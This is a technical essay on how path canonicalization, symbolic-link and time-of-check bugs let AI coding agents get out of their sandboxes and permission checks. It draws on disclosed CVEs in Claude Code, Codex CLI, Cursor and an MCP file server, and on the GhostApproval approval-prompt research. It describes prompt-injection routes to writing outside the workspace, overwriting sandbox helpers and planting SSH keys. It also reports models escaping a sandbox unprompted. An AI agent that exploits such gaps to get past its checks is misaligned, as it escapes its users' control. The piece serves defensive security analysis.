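# Canonicalization and time-of-check bugs in sandboxes for AI agents

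## Three old bugs and the layers of an agent's sandbox

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a shell (the program that carries out typed commands), a file editor or a browser. The model proposes an action, ordinary software performs it, and the result goes back to the model as input for the next step. An agent can delete files, start programs and send data across a network, so the companies that build agents run them in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to limit which files, programs and networks the agent's code can reach. The workspace is the folder in which the agent may work.

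In many of the sandbox failures that researchers disclosed in 2025 and 2026, the software checks one thing and then acts on another. It may approve a name that leads to a file it never considered, or approve a file that somebody then replaces. It may also check the rights of the program making a request but not those of the person behind it. Computer scientists were already writing about such faults in the 1970s and 1980s.

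### The compiler and the billing file

The best-known example comes from Norm Hardy, an operating-system engineer. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), he described an accident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics about how people used the programming language. It kept them in a file in its own system folder, so the staff had given it standing permission to write in that folder.

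The company's billing records were in the same folder. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler held a licence for the folder, even though the customer had no authority over it. The debugging output overwrote the billing records.

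The name of this bug comes from Hardy's title. A confused deputy is a program that someone misleads into using its authority to do something they aren't allowed to do themselves.

The story has lasted because the obvious repairs, which Hardy went through, work badly. The compiler could refuse to write in other people's folders, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse to write in its own system folder, but the folder had not been named when the programmers wrote the code, and some people had legitimate reasons to use it. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to revise the compiler every time a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody granted the licence in a different part of the system. Meanwhile, the rules that decided whether a program could open a file kept growing, until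 the last version Hardy wrote down needed fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the licence, and could not specify which to use for each file. The licence is an example of ambient authority, which is permission that a program always holds and applies to any name it receives. Tymshare added a way for programs to switch between their two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy came to prefer capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry the permission to use it.

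### Names that lead somewhere else

A simpler mistake, which involves no deputy, is to compare the text of locations when the rule is about folders. Suppose a product lets an agent write only in a folder called "report", and the programmer enforces this by checking whether the requested location begins with the permitted folder's name. The check also accepts a neighbouring folder called "report-old", because its name begins with the same letters.

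Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a similar but harmless problem in its rule language, where an asterisk stands for any text. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, a rule with the asterisk directly after "ls", the command that lists a folder, also matches "lsof", a different program. With a space before the asterisk, the rule matches only the intended command.

Path traversal and symbolic links can also make a name that looks local refer to a file elsewhere. Path traversal uses a file name that leads outside the folder it was supposed to stay in, usually because part of the name stands for "one level up". A symbolic link is a file that stands for another path, so opening it opens the other file. The standard defence is canonicalization, which means converting the many possible names of an object into one standard name before any decision about access to it.

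*Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) draws on several years of work on a research sandbox called Janus to show that working out which file a name refers to is harder than it sounds. If the last part of a name is a symbolic link, the checker has to decide whether to follow it. The file system can start at a different directory for different programs on the same machine. Some names on Linux refer to whichever program looks them up, so a checker that resolves such a name itself may arrive at a different place from the program it is watching. The Janus team wrote its own canonicalization code and got it wrong. The version that worked called the routine inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, on behalf of the watched program, which also made the rest of the checker several hundred lines shorter.

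Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) warns other builders to resolve symbolic links before they validate a path. If they validate first, a link inside a permitted folder can point outside it, and the check will have approved only the link's own location.

### A file that changes after the check

A time-of-check bug lets something change after a program checks it but before the program uses it, so even a perfect check of the right file can be out of date. Engineers also call this TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use". *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses* (Bishop and Dilger, 1996) traced this type of bug to two American studies of operating-system security from 1976 and 1978. It still occurs, and one public copy of the *Time-of-check Time-of-use (TOCTOU) Race Condition* entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a standard catalogue of programming flaws,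 links to 1,408 recorded vulnerabilities.

One of Bishop and Dilger's examples is a program that delivered mail on Unix machines. It ran with the administrator's full rights because it had to write into every user's mailbox. Before adding a letter, it checked that the mailbox was an ordinary file and not a symbolic link, then opened the mailbox by name and wrote to it. Between the check and the opening, a user could delete the mailbox and put a link to the system's password file in its place. The program would then write the letter into the password file, even though the check had been accurate when it was made.

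Bishop and Dilger separated two conditions that must both hold before anyone can exploit such a flaw. The program must leave an interval between two steps that depend on each other, which they called the programming condition. And someone untrusted must be able to change, during that interval, what the name refers to, which they called the environmental condition. They put the second condition in a short formula. Let w(I, x) be true if an untrusted user can change what x refers to during the interval I. For a file f that lies inside folders d₁ to dₙ,

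w(I, d₁/d₂/…/dₙ/f) = w(I, d₁) ∨ w(I, d₂) ∨ … ∨ w(I, dₙ) ∨ w(I, f)

where ∨ means "or". One loose folder anywhere along the path is enough to make the whole name untrustworthy, however well the administrator has protected the file at the end of it. A symbolic link counts as all the parts of the path it stands for. The trouble comes from looking a name up afresh at every use; a program that opens the file once and then keeps hold of the open file avoids this kind of swap.

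An agent's workspace meets the environmental condition by design, because the agent has to create, rename and delete files there. The agent, or a program it has left running, can therefore change any name that is checked inside the workspace. Whether the programming condition also holds depends on whoever wrote the product.

Finding the intervals is laborious. Bishop and Dilger's prototype scanner flagged 24 candidates in one version of the mail server sendmail, and their analysis revealed a previously unreported race. They also showed that no program can solve the detection problem in general.

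### Checks that stand in front of the operating system

By the early 2000s, many researchers and some antivirus companies were trying to confine untrusted programs with system call wrappers. A system call is a program's request to the kernel, such as to open a file or connect to an address. A wrapper intercepts the request, compares it with a policy, and allows or refuses it. Wrappers were attractive because they didn't require changes to the kernel's own code. Permission checks in today's agents work in much the same way, one level further from the kernel, so the wrappers' record is relevant to them.

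Garfinkel sorted the Janus team's mistakes into groups, several of which bear directly on agents. One group came from keeping a separate copy of information that the operating system maintains. Janus had to know which of two network protocols a program's connection used, so it recorded the protocol when the program created the connection. The programmers had overlooked a system call that lets a program replace one connection with another. After such a replacement, the record was wrong, and Janus approved actions its policy forbade. Although the programmers knew Unix well and others had reviewed their code, the mistake survived for several years until a rewrite.

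Symbolic links gave the team more trouble than anything else, and Garfinkel described three rules that failed to solve the problem. The first barred the confined program from creating links to forbidden files, but such links might already exist. The second barred it from creating or renaming any links, but it could still rename the folders around them. The third barred it from opening links at all, but this applied only to the last part of a path, and any earlier folder in the path could also be a link. Garfinkel concluded that restricting operations one by one did not seem able to solve the problem in general.

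Another group of mistakes involved other programs on the machine. A confined program that cannot read a file may be able to get an unconfined helper to read it. Garfinkel's example was a background service that looks up user accounts for any caller, which is the same problem as Hardy's compiler. MIT students were still reading Garfinkel's paper in 2025, for a lecture on *System call interposition*.

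Garfinkel had described these races from a builder's side. In 2007 Robert Watson, a researcher at Cambridge, examined how often an attacker could win them. His paper, *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, starts from the reference monitor, an idea security engineers had prized since 1972. A reference monitor is a checkpoint that nobody can tamper with, that every request must pass and that is small enough to verify. A wrapper looks like one on a diagram, but it reads the file name from the program's memory, and the kernel reads it again a moment later. If another part of the program changes that memory between the two reads, the kernel uses a different name from the one the wrapper approved.

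Watson attacked three wrapper systems and succeeded against all of them. In one toolkit, 16 of the 23 wrappers written for Unix had at least one flaw of this kind. Watson confirmed a sample by experiment and found the rest by reading the code. The gap between the two readings was often 5,000 to 15,000 processor cycles, or two to five millionths of a second on the test machine. In a system that consulted a separate process before deciding, the gap exceeded 100,000 cycles. The length of the gap made no measurable difference to the effort required, and Watson's attacks worked every time. An approval prompt can leave a gap about a million times longer than the narrow ones, because a person reads the question for several seconds before clicking.

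Some of the attacks targeted the log rather than the access rules. The wrapper recorded a harmless command while the kernel ran a different one. Anyone reviewing the log later would have had no reason to be suspicious, and a user looking at an approval prompt is in a similar position.

Watson also distinguished changing the text of a request from changing what the text means. A designer can prevent the first by copying the request somewhere safe and using only the copy, but someone can still replace the folder that the copied name refers to. Several existing defences protected only the text, and some had other flaws. Watson concluded that checks belong inside the kernel, where the code that decides can lock the object until the operation is over, but that a careless programmer can still create a race there.

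### The layers around a coding agent

A modern coding agent has several layers of protection, and each checks something different. Claude Code is a convenient example because Anthropic documents it in detail.

The permission layer allows, denies or asks about each tool call before it runs. In Claude Code, users and administrators write the rules, and the software applies matching "deny" rules first, then "ask" rules, then "allow" rules. Instructions in a prompt may change what the model attempts, but the surrounding program, not the model, enforces the rules.

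The permission layer checks shell commands as text. It splits a compound command into its parts, compares each part with the rules, and prompts the user if it cannot parse the command. A rule may not match the same program started another way, and Anthropic writes that such a rule "isn't a security boundary around the program". The checks for the built-in file tools go further and reflect much of the history above. When a path runs through a symbolic link, an "allow" rule applies only if both the requested name and the real file match it, while a "deny" rule applies if either matches. When the tool opens the file, it confirms that the path still leads to the approved location. These checks cover only the file tools and the file commands that Claude Code recognises. If the agent writes a script that opens a forbidden file, the permission layer does not detect the access.

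When the rules require approval for a sensitive action, the product first shows the user an approval prompt. This helps only if the user pays attention to it. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of prompts and looked at each one less carefully the more of them they saw. The company has since offered an automatic mode in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place. That model misses about 17% of what Anthropic calls overeager behaviours.

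The operating-system sandbox sits beneath these layers. Claude Code uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. As Anthropic describes the setup, commands can read files and write inside the workspace, but they have no network access unless someone grants it. The operating system enforces these limits on each command and every process it starts, regardless of the command's text, so the limits also apply to the script that gets past the earlier checks. Permission prompts fell by 84% after Anthropic introduced the sandbox. By default, most sandboxed shell commands now run without a prompt, so the sandbox often replaces human approval, and a command that exploits a hole in it may run without anyone reviewing it.

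The sandbox has a narrower reach than its name suggests. According to the documentation in which Anthropic compares ways of isolating Claude Code, the built-in version restricts shell commands only. Three other things run directly on the user's machine:

- the built-in tools that read and edit files;
- MCP servers, which are programs that offer an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections;
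- hooks, which are commands the user has set to run automatically at certain moments, for instance before each tool call.

Anthropic therefore calls the built-in sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work. The University of Vermont similarly warns its staff and students that the permission rules govern the file tools, the sandbox governs shell commands and their child processes, and a restriction in one does not automatically apply to the other. A user who blocks a folder in only one of them may wrongly assume that the agent cannot reach it.

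A user can put all of Claude Code behind one boundary by running it inside a sandbox runtime, a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic publishes a separate sandbox runtime that wraps the entire process. A container gives a program its own view of the file system but shares the host's kernel, while a virtual machine has its own kernel. The timing of checks still matters in the sandbox runtime. On macOS, the runtime checks its list of forbidden locations at each write. On Linux, it builds the list once, at launch, so the list doesn't cover anything the session creates later. Anthropic documents this difference and tells users to review what an unattended Linux session has created.

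Nearly every design keeps some helper programs outside the sandbox, because the agent needs them to fetch web pages, hold passwords and start the sandbox itself. In Anthropic's cloud version, one proxy filters network traffic and another keeps the user's GitHub token out of the agent's reach. On a user's own machine, a privileged part of Claude Code runs outside the sandbox and decides whether to apply it to each command. Anthropic acknowledges that a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can get this process to run something without the sandbox.

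The company's Cowork product, a version for office work, originally had no such process, since everything ran inside a virtual machine. But whenever the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent's main loop outside. It later moved local MCP servers out too, partly because some of them had to communicate with other programs on the host. Anthropic judges that moving the loop weakened security only slightly, because code that the agent executes still runs inside the virtual machine. That is reasonable for the code, but more of the product now runs outside the boundary with its own authority and acts on requests from inside, which puts it in the same position as Hardy's compiler.

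### An agent that obeys strangers

The model is also a deputy, and an unusually easy one to misdirect. Hardy's customer had to discover the name of a file, but someone who wants to misuse an agent may only have to leave a sentence in a file, page or message that the agent will read. Prompt injection is text like this that the agent takes as an instruction.

The name "prompt injection" invites comparison with SQL injection, an old attack in which a database runs text typed into a web form as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests prompt injection can be cured too. Databases treat commands and data differently, so engineers could separate the two for good. A language model receives one stream of text and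 predicts what comes next. If a recruiter's system asks a model to assess a CV that contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate, nothing marks those instructions as the applicant's. David C calls such a model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model, on this view, they can only make the confusion rarer and limit the damage.

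Anthropic reports that, on one benchmark of prompt injection, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and around 5 to 6% of the time after a hundred attempts that adapted to the model's responses. That is a strong defence by the standards of the field, but it still fits David C's account, because an attacker can usually try again.

Attacks are harder to stop when the instructions come through the legitimate user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked an employee into pasting a prepared prompt into Claude Code. The prompt mixed ordinary setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Nothing looked anomalous because the request did come from the user, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on what the agent could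 reach would have helped.

Ambient authority makes these bugs damaging. On a developer's laptop, an agent normally acts with the developer's rights, whether it is processing text from its user or from a web page. David C passes on a rule from a public exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes material from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule suits a program that sorts incoming mail, but it works less well for a coding agent, which spends much of its time reading code that strangers wrote and needs to change files while it does so.

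Prompt injection alone does not let an agent escape its sandbox. If the sandbox is sound, an agent following an attacker's instructions can do only what the sandbox permits, though that may still be harmful. To escape, the agent needs a name that the check misjudges, a file that changes between the check and its use, or a helper outside the sandbox that will act for it. If such a flaw exists, the model might also find it during its ordinary work, without an attacker.

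### Three grades of "unprompted"

Reports of "sandbox escapes" often conflate whether such openings exist with whether models find them on their own. The second question depends largely on what the model had been told. An action counts as unprompted if the model took it without any instruction to escape or to get around a restriction. There are three levels of instruction to distinguish.

In the simplest case, someone tells the agent to escape. For example, a researcher puts a model in a container and asks it to fetch a file from outside. If it succeeds, we learn that it is able to escape, but almost nothing about what it would do with an everyday task. This case also includes escapes that follow an injected instruction to break out, because the model was told to escape, though not by its user.

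A less clear grade covers cases where the permission layer blocks a step and the user, or a standing instruction in the prompt, tells the agent to finish the job anyway. Nobody has asked for an escape, but a model could fairly read the instruction as permission to look for another route, and it is hard to say how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the person pushing it. Whether such a case counts as "unprompted" depends on the exact wording of the instruction, so any report should quote it.

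The most important grade for judging a model's own tendencies is the one where the agent's task includes no mention of the boundary. The agent has to fix a bug or answer a question, a restriction happens to be in the way, and the agent gets around it. Even then, an agent may write through a symbolic link and land outside its workspace without any sign that it had recognised a limit. That is a fault in the sandbox and weak evidence about the model. The evidence is much stronger if the record contains an earlier refusal, or reasoning in which the model mentions the restriction before it finds a way past it.

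Anthropic has written that its models have "helpfully" escaped a sandbox to complete a task. It lists this under model misbehaviour, its heading for harmful actions that no one asked for, which means no one told the models to escape. Anthropic's account doesn't include the instructions they were given, so the episode could belong to either of the other two grades.

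## Path checks that compared names instead of files

Anthropic's filesystem server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) lets an AI application list, read, create and change files on the user's machine. It is one of a set of reference servers that show developers how to use the protocol. Users give it a list of permitted folders when it starts, and it is supposed to refuse access to anything outside them. Such a server often runs outside any sandbox, so that list may be the only limit on it.

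*EscapeRoute*, by Elad Beber of the security company Cymulate, describes two ways to bypass the list, both of which Beber found in March 2025. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the code editor Cursor had similar flaws. The vendors have fixed all the flaws described here. In each case the software checked one location and then used another, but the programmers had made four different mistakes.

### Comparing text

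The simpler of Beber's two findings is CVE-2025-53110, an entry in the public catalogue of disclosed software vulnerabilities. The server made the "report" and "report-old" mistake by checking only that the requested location began with the text of a permitted folder, then using the whole location. Anyone who could get the agent to ask for a neighbouring folder whose name began with the permitted folder's name could list, read and write files in it.

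A correct test compares whole names, one level at a time. If the permitted folder is d₁/d₂/…/dₘ and the requested location is p₁/p₂/…/pₙ, the location is inside the folder when

n ≥ m and pᵢ = dᵢ for every i from 1 to m

The server's test was weaker because pₘ only had to begin with the last name, dₘ. Even the correct test works only after canonicalization. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025), a copy of the maintainers' advisory, credits Beber and tells users to upgrade to version 2025.7.1.

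Beber found the same mistake, CVE-2025-54794, in Claude Code's check that a file was inside the workspace. MITRE's official record, *Claude Code Research Preview has a Path Restriction Bypass* (2025), gives the cause as "prefix matching instead of canonical path comparison".

Exploiting this required a folder whose name began with the workspace's name, or a way to create one, and a way to get untrusted text in front of the model. People often keep an old copy of a project beside the current one under a slightly longer name, which would meet the first condition. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.2.111. By the time it published the advisory in August 2025, it had already forced everyone on versions before 1.0.24 to update, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), so the announcement did not put current users at risk.

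Text comparison can also be too literal, which causes a list of protected files to miss some of the names that refer to them. Cursor requires a person's approval before its agent overwrites certain sensitive files, but NTFS, the usual file system on Windows, accepts more than one spelling for the same file. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-64108* describes how, in Cursor 1.7.44 and earlier, an attacker using prompt injection could exploit such quirks to bypass the protection and overwrite those files. Changing some of them could let the attacker run code on the machine. Cursor fixed this in version 2.0. Canonicalization helps both with this problem and with lists of permitted folders, where a loose comparison lets in too much, provided the software then compares whole names.

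### Checking the link and reading its target

Before version 2.1.7, Claude Code did not strictly enforce users' deny rules when the agent reached a file through a symbolic link. It compared the link's name with the rules, found no match, and read the file the link pointed to. MITRE's *Claude Code Has Permission Deny Bypass Through Symbolic Links* (2026) records this as CVE-2026-25724.

The flaw affected people who had configured a restriction and had reason to think it worked. Claude Code's current rules apply to both the link and its target, so a link can reduce the agent's access but never expand it.

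GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's thanks to "ofirh", a user of the bug-reporting platform HackerOne. Terra Security's *When AI Becomes the Attack Surface* is the finder's own account. The researcher had noticed that several automated security-testing tools were little more than wrappers around Claude Code, and wondered what would happen if someone ran one on a malicious repository. The researcher found the bug by reading the permissions documentation and testing it. Elsewhere on its website, Terra Security credits the discovery to "Terra's agents", but the detailed account describes a person doing the work.

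Terra Security concedes that the bypass may not look severe on its own. It becomes more serious when an attacker has prepared the repository. The attacker can include a link to a private file on the user's machine, along with a code comment suggesting that the linked file deserves attention. An agent asked to look for security problems has good reason to open it. To steal the contents, the attacker would also have to get them out of the session, but the advisory describes only how the file is read.

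The comment persuades the model to look, but the deny rule was meant to hold whatever the model had been persuaded of. The rule failed because of an ordinary link bug, which Anthropic fixed in the software without making the model harder to fool. Terra Security is therefore half right to present the case as a new kind of attack that works through meaning instead of flaws in code.

### Letting the model choose the boundary

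The sandbox in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, was meant to limit writing to the folder where the user started the session. Each command also has a working folder, which it uses to resolve relative paths, and the model can propose one along with the command. In versions 0.2.0 to 0.38.0, Codex could treat the model's proposed folder as the area where the sandbox allowed writing. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-59532 Detail*, the agent could then write files and run commands wherever the Codex process itself had permission.

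Here, the party being confined had chosen the sandbox's boundary, so the sandbox could resolve every link, compare file and folder correctly, and still protect nothing.

The agent could trigger this without bad intentions or an attacker. A model trying to run a test in a neighbouring project might reasonably name that project's folder, which could move the writable area there. A log of such a session would show a write outside the workspace, but that would be very weak evidence that the model was inclined to break rules.

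The block on network access still worked, which made it harder for code in the sandbox to send data out. OpenAI fixed the bug in version 0.39.0, which bases the boundary on the folder where the user started the session, and canonicalizes and validates it. GitLab's *CVE-2025-59532* (2025), a copy of OpenAI's September 2025 advisory, credits Tzanko Matev of Codetracer with reporting the bug.

Five months later Cato AI Labs, the research group of the security company Cato Networks, reported the same mistake to Cursor. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-50548 Detail*, Cursor's sandbox let each command write in its working folder, and the agent could set that folder to one outside the workspace. In *DuneSlide*, the group's account of this flaw and a related one, Itay Ravia (2026) suggests why programmers overlook it. In traditional software, a remote attacker can't control the working folder of a sandboxed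 operation, so the setting looks like an internal detail. In a coding agent, the model chooses the folder, and a web page it has just read can influence that choice.

### Failing open

A program can resolve a link only if it can follow the whole path. Agents often create new files, and a file that doesn't exist yet has no real location to look up. Programmers therefore need a separate rule for when resolution fails. A check that can't be completed fails open if it allows the action and fails closed if it refuses.

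Beber's other finding, CVE-2025-53109, came from such a rule. The filesystem server resolved the link, compared the real location with the permitted folders, and raised an error if the target was outside them. But the programmers had placed this check inside a block of code whose error handler was meant for new files. The handler also caught the rejection and treated it as a sign that the file did not exist. It then checked only the folder containing the link, which was permitted, and returned the link's original name for the server to use.

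So the server had computed the correct result and then discarded it. This bug was much worse than the prefix mistake because a link can point anywhere, so an attacker could read or change any file that the server's account could reach. Beber showed that an attacker could also run a program by writing a file that macOS acts on at the next login. If the server ran with administrator rights, the attacker could take over the machine.

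Beber reported both server flaws on the day of discovery, 30 March 2025. Anthropic acknowledged them on 1 May and released the repaired version on 1 July. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025) lists the fixed version as 2025.7.1 but doesn't describe the new code. At a minimum, a repair has to distinguish a file that doesn't exist from one that is forbidden.

During these tests Claude rechecked its list of permitted folders, noticed that a folder it had just used was not on it, and remarked that this might be a security vulnerability. A model can therefore recognise such a gap from ordinary tool results, though here Claude did so only after the software had allowed the access. Because Beber had asked for that access, the episode is not evidence that the model would cross a boundary unprompted.

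CVE-2026-50549, in Cursor, is a purer example of failing open. Before its agent wrote a file, Cursor canonicalized the path to check that it was inside the workspace. If canonicalization failed, Cursor used the original, unresolved path instead. For a link inside the workspace, that path passed the check, so Cursor didn't ask for approval and wrote the file wherever the link pointed.

According to MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026), resolution could fail because the target did not exist or because part of the path was unreadable. An agent that can create links and change permissions in its workspace can cause either failure on purpose and use the fallback to bypass the check. Both failures also happen by accident in ordinary use, which may be why falling back seemed harmless.

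The agent could overwrite the helper program that Cursor used to apply its sandbox, so later commands would run without a sandbox. A harmless request from the user could lead to this if the agent came across an attacker's instructions while carrying it out.

Cato AI Labs reported this flaw and the working-folder flaw on 19 February 2026, and Cursor rejected both reports four days later. According to Ravia, Cursor argued that its threat model, the list of dangers a product is meant to withstand, did not cover misuse of MCP servers, even standard and innocent ones. Cato AI Labs took the reports to Cursor's security team, which reopened them. Version 3.0, released on 2 April, fixed both flaws, though Cursor didn't confirm the fix for links until June.

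Nil Ashkenazi and Philip Tsukerman (2026) reported in *Bad Vibes*, a talk at the Black Hat Asia security conference, that most agents took the same shortcut of returning the original path when resolution failed. The teams probably arrived at it independently, because it is the natural thing to write for a programmer who sees a failed lookup as a nuisance to work around.

An agent that failed closed by refusing every path it could not resolve could hardly create a file. A more practical rule for a new file is to resolve the nearest folder that exists, check that no remaining part of the path is a link, and ask the user if there is still any doubt. Claude Code's permission layer similarly asks the user about shell commands it cannot parse. Even a correctly resolved path may lead somewhere else by the time of the write, and no rule about names can prevent that timing problem.

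This mistake tends to be hard to recognize from official classifications. In both CVE-2025-53109 and CVE-2026-50549, the programmers had written a check for links, and the vulnerability was in the code that ran when the check raised an error. The catalogue entries classify both as improper link resolution, so someone reading only that label might think the programmers had forgotten about links.

### Why the severity scores range from 2.3 to 9.3

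Most public vulnerability records include a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) derives the base score from the flaw's lasting characteristics, such as how an attacker reaches it, what the attacker needs beforehand and how much harm follows. The base score does not measure how likely an attack is. Many records also include a score under the older version 3.1.

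All the version 4.0 scores below assume a remote attacker and a low-complexity attack, but their other assumptions differ. Tenable's *CVSSv4 is coming* explains that "attack requirements" are specific conditions that must already hold on the target, and that "passive" interaction is something a user does involuntarily, without knowingly helping the attacker.

| Flaw | CVSS 4.0 | Attack requirements | Access needed beforehand | User's part | Harm assumed in 4.0 | CVSS 3.1 |
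|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code deny rules (CVE-2026-25724) | 2.3 | Yes | None | Passive | Low | 7.5 |
| MCP server links (CVE-2025-53109) | 7.3 | Yes | None | Passive | High, mostly to other systems | 9.6 |
| Claude Code prefix (CVE-2025-54794) | 7.7 | Yes | None | Passive | High | 9.1 |
| Codex CLI boundary (CVE-2025-59532) | 8.6 | No | Low | Passive | High | 8.0 |
| Cursor fallback (CVE-2026-50549) | 9.3 | No | None | None | High | 9.8 |

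The server's prefix flaw, CVE-2025-53110, has the same pair of scores as its link flaw.

The scorer assumed the same attacker for both Claude Code flaws but gave the prefix flaw a CVSS score of 7.7 and the deny-rule flaw 2.3. The difference comes entirely from the harm. CVSS considers three kinds: loss of confidentiality (someone reads what they shouldn't), integrity (someone changes what they shouldn't) and availability (the system stops working). The scorer rated all three as high for the prefix flaw and low for the deny-rule flaw.

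That low rating is hard to reconcile with the record's description, which mentions only reading. It includes some damage to integrity and availability that the text doesn't support, and it rates the disclosure as minor even though users write deny rules for the files they most want to keep private. The version 3.1 score is 7.5, based on high loss of confidentiality and no other harm. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026), a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, shows both results, so the same bug is marked both "low" and "high".

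Under CVSS version 3.1, the deny-rule, prefix and Cursor flaws are all scored as exploitable by an attacker with no prior access and no help from the user. Their scores differ only in how many kinds of harm were rated as high. The deny-rule flaw has one and scores 7.5, the prefix flaw has two and scores 9.1, and the Cursor flaw has all three and scores 9.8 in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50549* (2026). The deny-rule flaw is therefore about two points below Cursor's, compared with seven points under version 4.0.

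Some of that larger gap reflects real differences. The deny-rule flaw mattered only if the user had written a deny rule and a suitable link was present, whereas Cursor's agent could create everything the attack needed. The different ratings for user interaction are less convincing. In both the Claude Code and Cursor cases, a person makes an ordinary request and the agent then reads something hostile. The Claude Code records list this as passive interaction, which lowers the score. The Cursor record lists no interaction, but includes the comment that the attack needs nothing "beyond a benign prompt".

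The score in the Codex record rests on yet another assumption, that the attacker already has some limited access to the system. This is odd for a flaw in which the dangerous value came from the model. CVSS has no obvious category for an agent that acts on a stranger's text with its user's rights, so scorers have to decide whether to treat it as the attacker, the victim or part of the faulty product. Cursor initially rejected the Cato reports because of much the same uncertainty.

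Scorers also have to decide where the faulty system ends. In OSV's *CVE-2025-53109* (2025), the rating for the filesystem server's link flaw lists no loss of confidentiality or integrity for the server itself and high losses for other systems. In effect, it treats the user's computer as separate from the server running on it. The Cursor rating places all the harm inside the vulnerable system, though the distinction would matter little to an attacker who could write any file on a laptop.

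CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, adds a coarser assessment to some CVE records. It judged that attackers could automate exploitation of the Cursor flaw and gain total control of the affected software. It judged that exploitation of the two Claude Code flaws could not be automated, and rated the technical impact as total for the prefix flaw and partial for the deny-rule flaw. It listed no known exploitation of any of the three when the records came out.

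Most flaws of this kind never get a CVE number, so they never get a public score. Ashkenazi and Tsukerman reported 43 file-access problems in 15 products and counted nine CVEs among them, including several that vendors had reserved but not yet published. They found that most large vendors fixed bugs quickly but were slow to assign CVE numbers. A coding agent with few CVEs may therefore have had just as many of these bugs as one with many CVEs.

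## Approval prompts that named one file while another was written

Many coding agents show an approval prompt before they change a file, so the user may catch a bad write that the path checks missed. In July 2026, Wiz's *GhostApproval* described how this safeguard failed in six popular coding assistants. Wiz is a cloud security company owned by Google, which makes one of the six assistants.

Wiz prepared a repository with a symbolic link that looked like one of the project's settings files but pointed to a file outside the workspace. Instructions in the repository told the agent to add text to the settings file. When a user asked for help setting up the project, the agent followed those instructions and changed the file the link pointed to. In the main demonstration, that file listed the keys allowed to log in to the user's machine, and the agent added an attacker's key, which let the attacker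 log in without a password.

All six agents wrote through the link, but they differed in what they showed the user and when. The last column of the table includes changes that vendors have made since Wiz published.

| Product | What the user saw | When the agent wrote | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo option | Before the option appeared | Fixed on 27 May 2026 |
| Claude Code | A prompt with the link's name | After approval | Anthropic rejected the report; current versions warn about links |
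| Augment | Neither a prompt nor an Undo option | Without approval | Vendor acknowledged the report; no fix for links found in its release notes |
| Cursor | A preview of the edit with the link's path | After approval | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A permission prompt with the link's path | After approval | Fixed on 22 May 2026 |
| Windsurf | Accept and Reject buttons | Before the buttons appeared | Vendor replaced the agent; the new one's editing tools refuse to write through links |

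### What the vendors changed

Amazon Web Services (AWS) made its fix in the language server, a background program that runs Amazon Q inside several code editors and usually updates itself. In its security bulletin *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), AWS attributes the second flaw to missing validation of symbolic links and thanks Wiz. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) gives that flaw a CVSS 4.0 score of 8.5.

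For Cursor, Wiz cites CVE-2026-50549, the flaw in which the software used the unresolved name when a path lookup failed. The CVE does not fully match what Wiz saw, because the official description reproduced by INCIBE concerns writes that needed no approval, while in Wiz's case a user approved an edit under a misleading name. Cursor seems to have treated both as one problem with links.

When Wiz published its findings, Windsurf and Augment were the two products whose makers had acknowledged the report but not released a fix. Windsurf's maker, Cognition, received the report on 2 March and acknowledged it on 23 June. By then the product had a new name, which *Devin Desktop and the multi-agent future of software engineering* (Wu and Wang, 2026) had announced on 2 June.

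The renamed product came with Cascade, the agent available when Wiz reported the flaw, and the newer Devin Local. In release notes dated 1 August, Cognition (2026) wrote that Devin Local's editing tools now block writes through symbolic links, so that nobody can redirect an approved edit to an unexpected file. Cognition removed Cascade from the desktop product on 8 September, but administrators at business customers can still keep it in the plugin for JetBrains editors, according to the company's documentation.

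It is less clear whether Augment has fixed the flaw. Augment Code's *VSCode Extension 0.890.2 Release Notes* (2026), which cover the last stable release of its VS Code extension before the disclosure, list no fix related to links. Neither do the entries from 14 September to 24 November in Augment Code's *What's New* (2026). Vendors sometimes fix security flaws without announcing it, so this doesn't show that the flaw remains.

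Augment has added some related protections. Its command-line tool began requiring approval before saving to sensitive locations on 30 July, according to Augment Code's *Auggie CLI 0.34.0 Release Notes* (2026). In September, its editor extensions began asking before the agent reads files that look sensitive, such as private keys. The notes don't specify whether these checks apply to a link's own name or to the file it points to, a distinction that would matter in Wiz's test.

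### Following the link and misdescribing the edit

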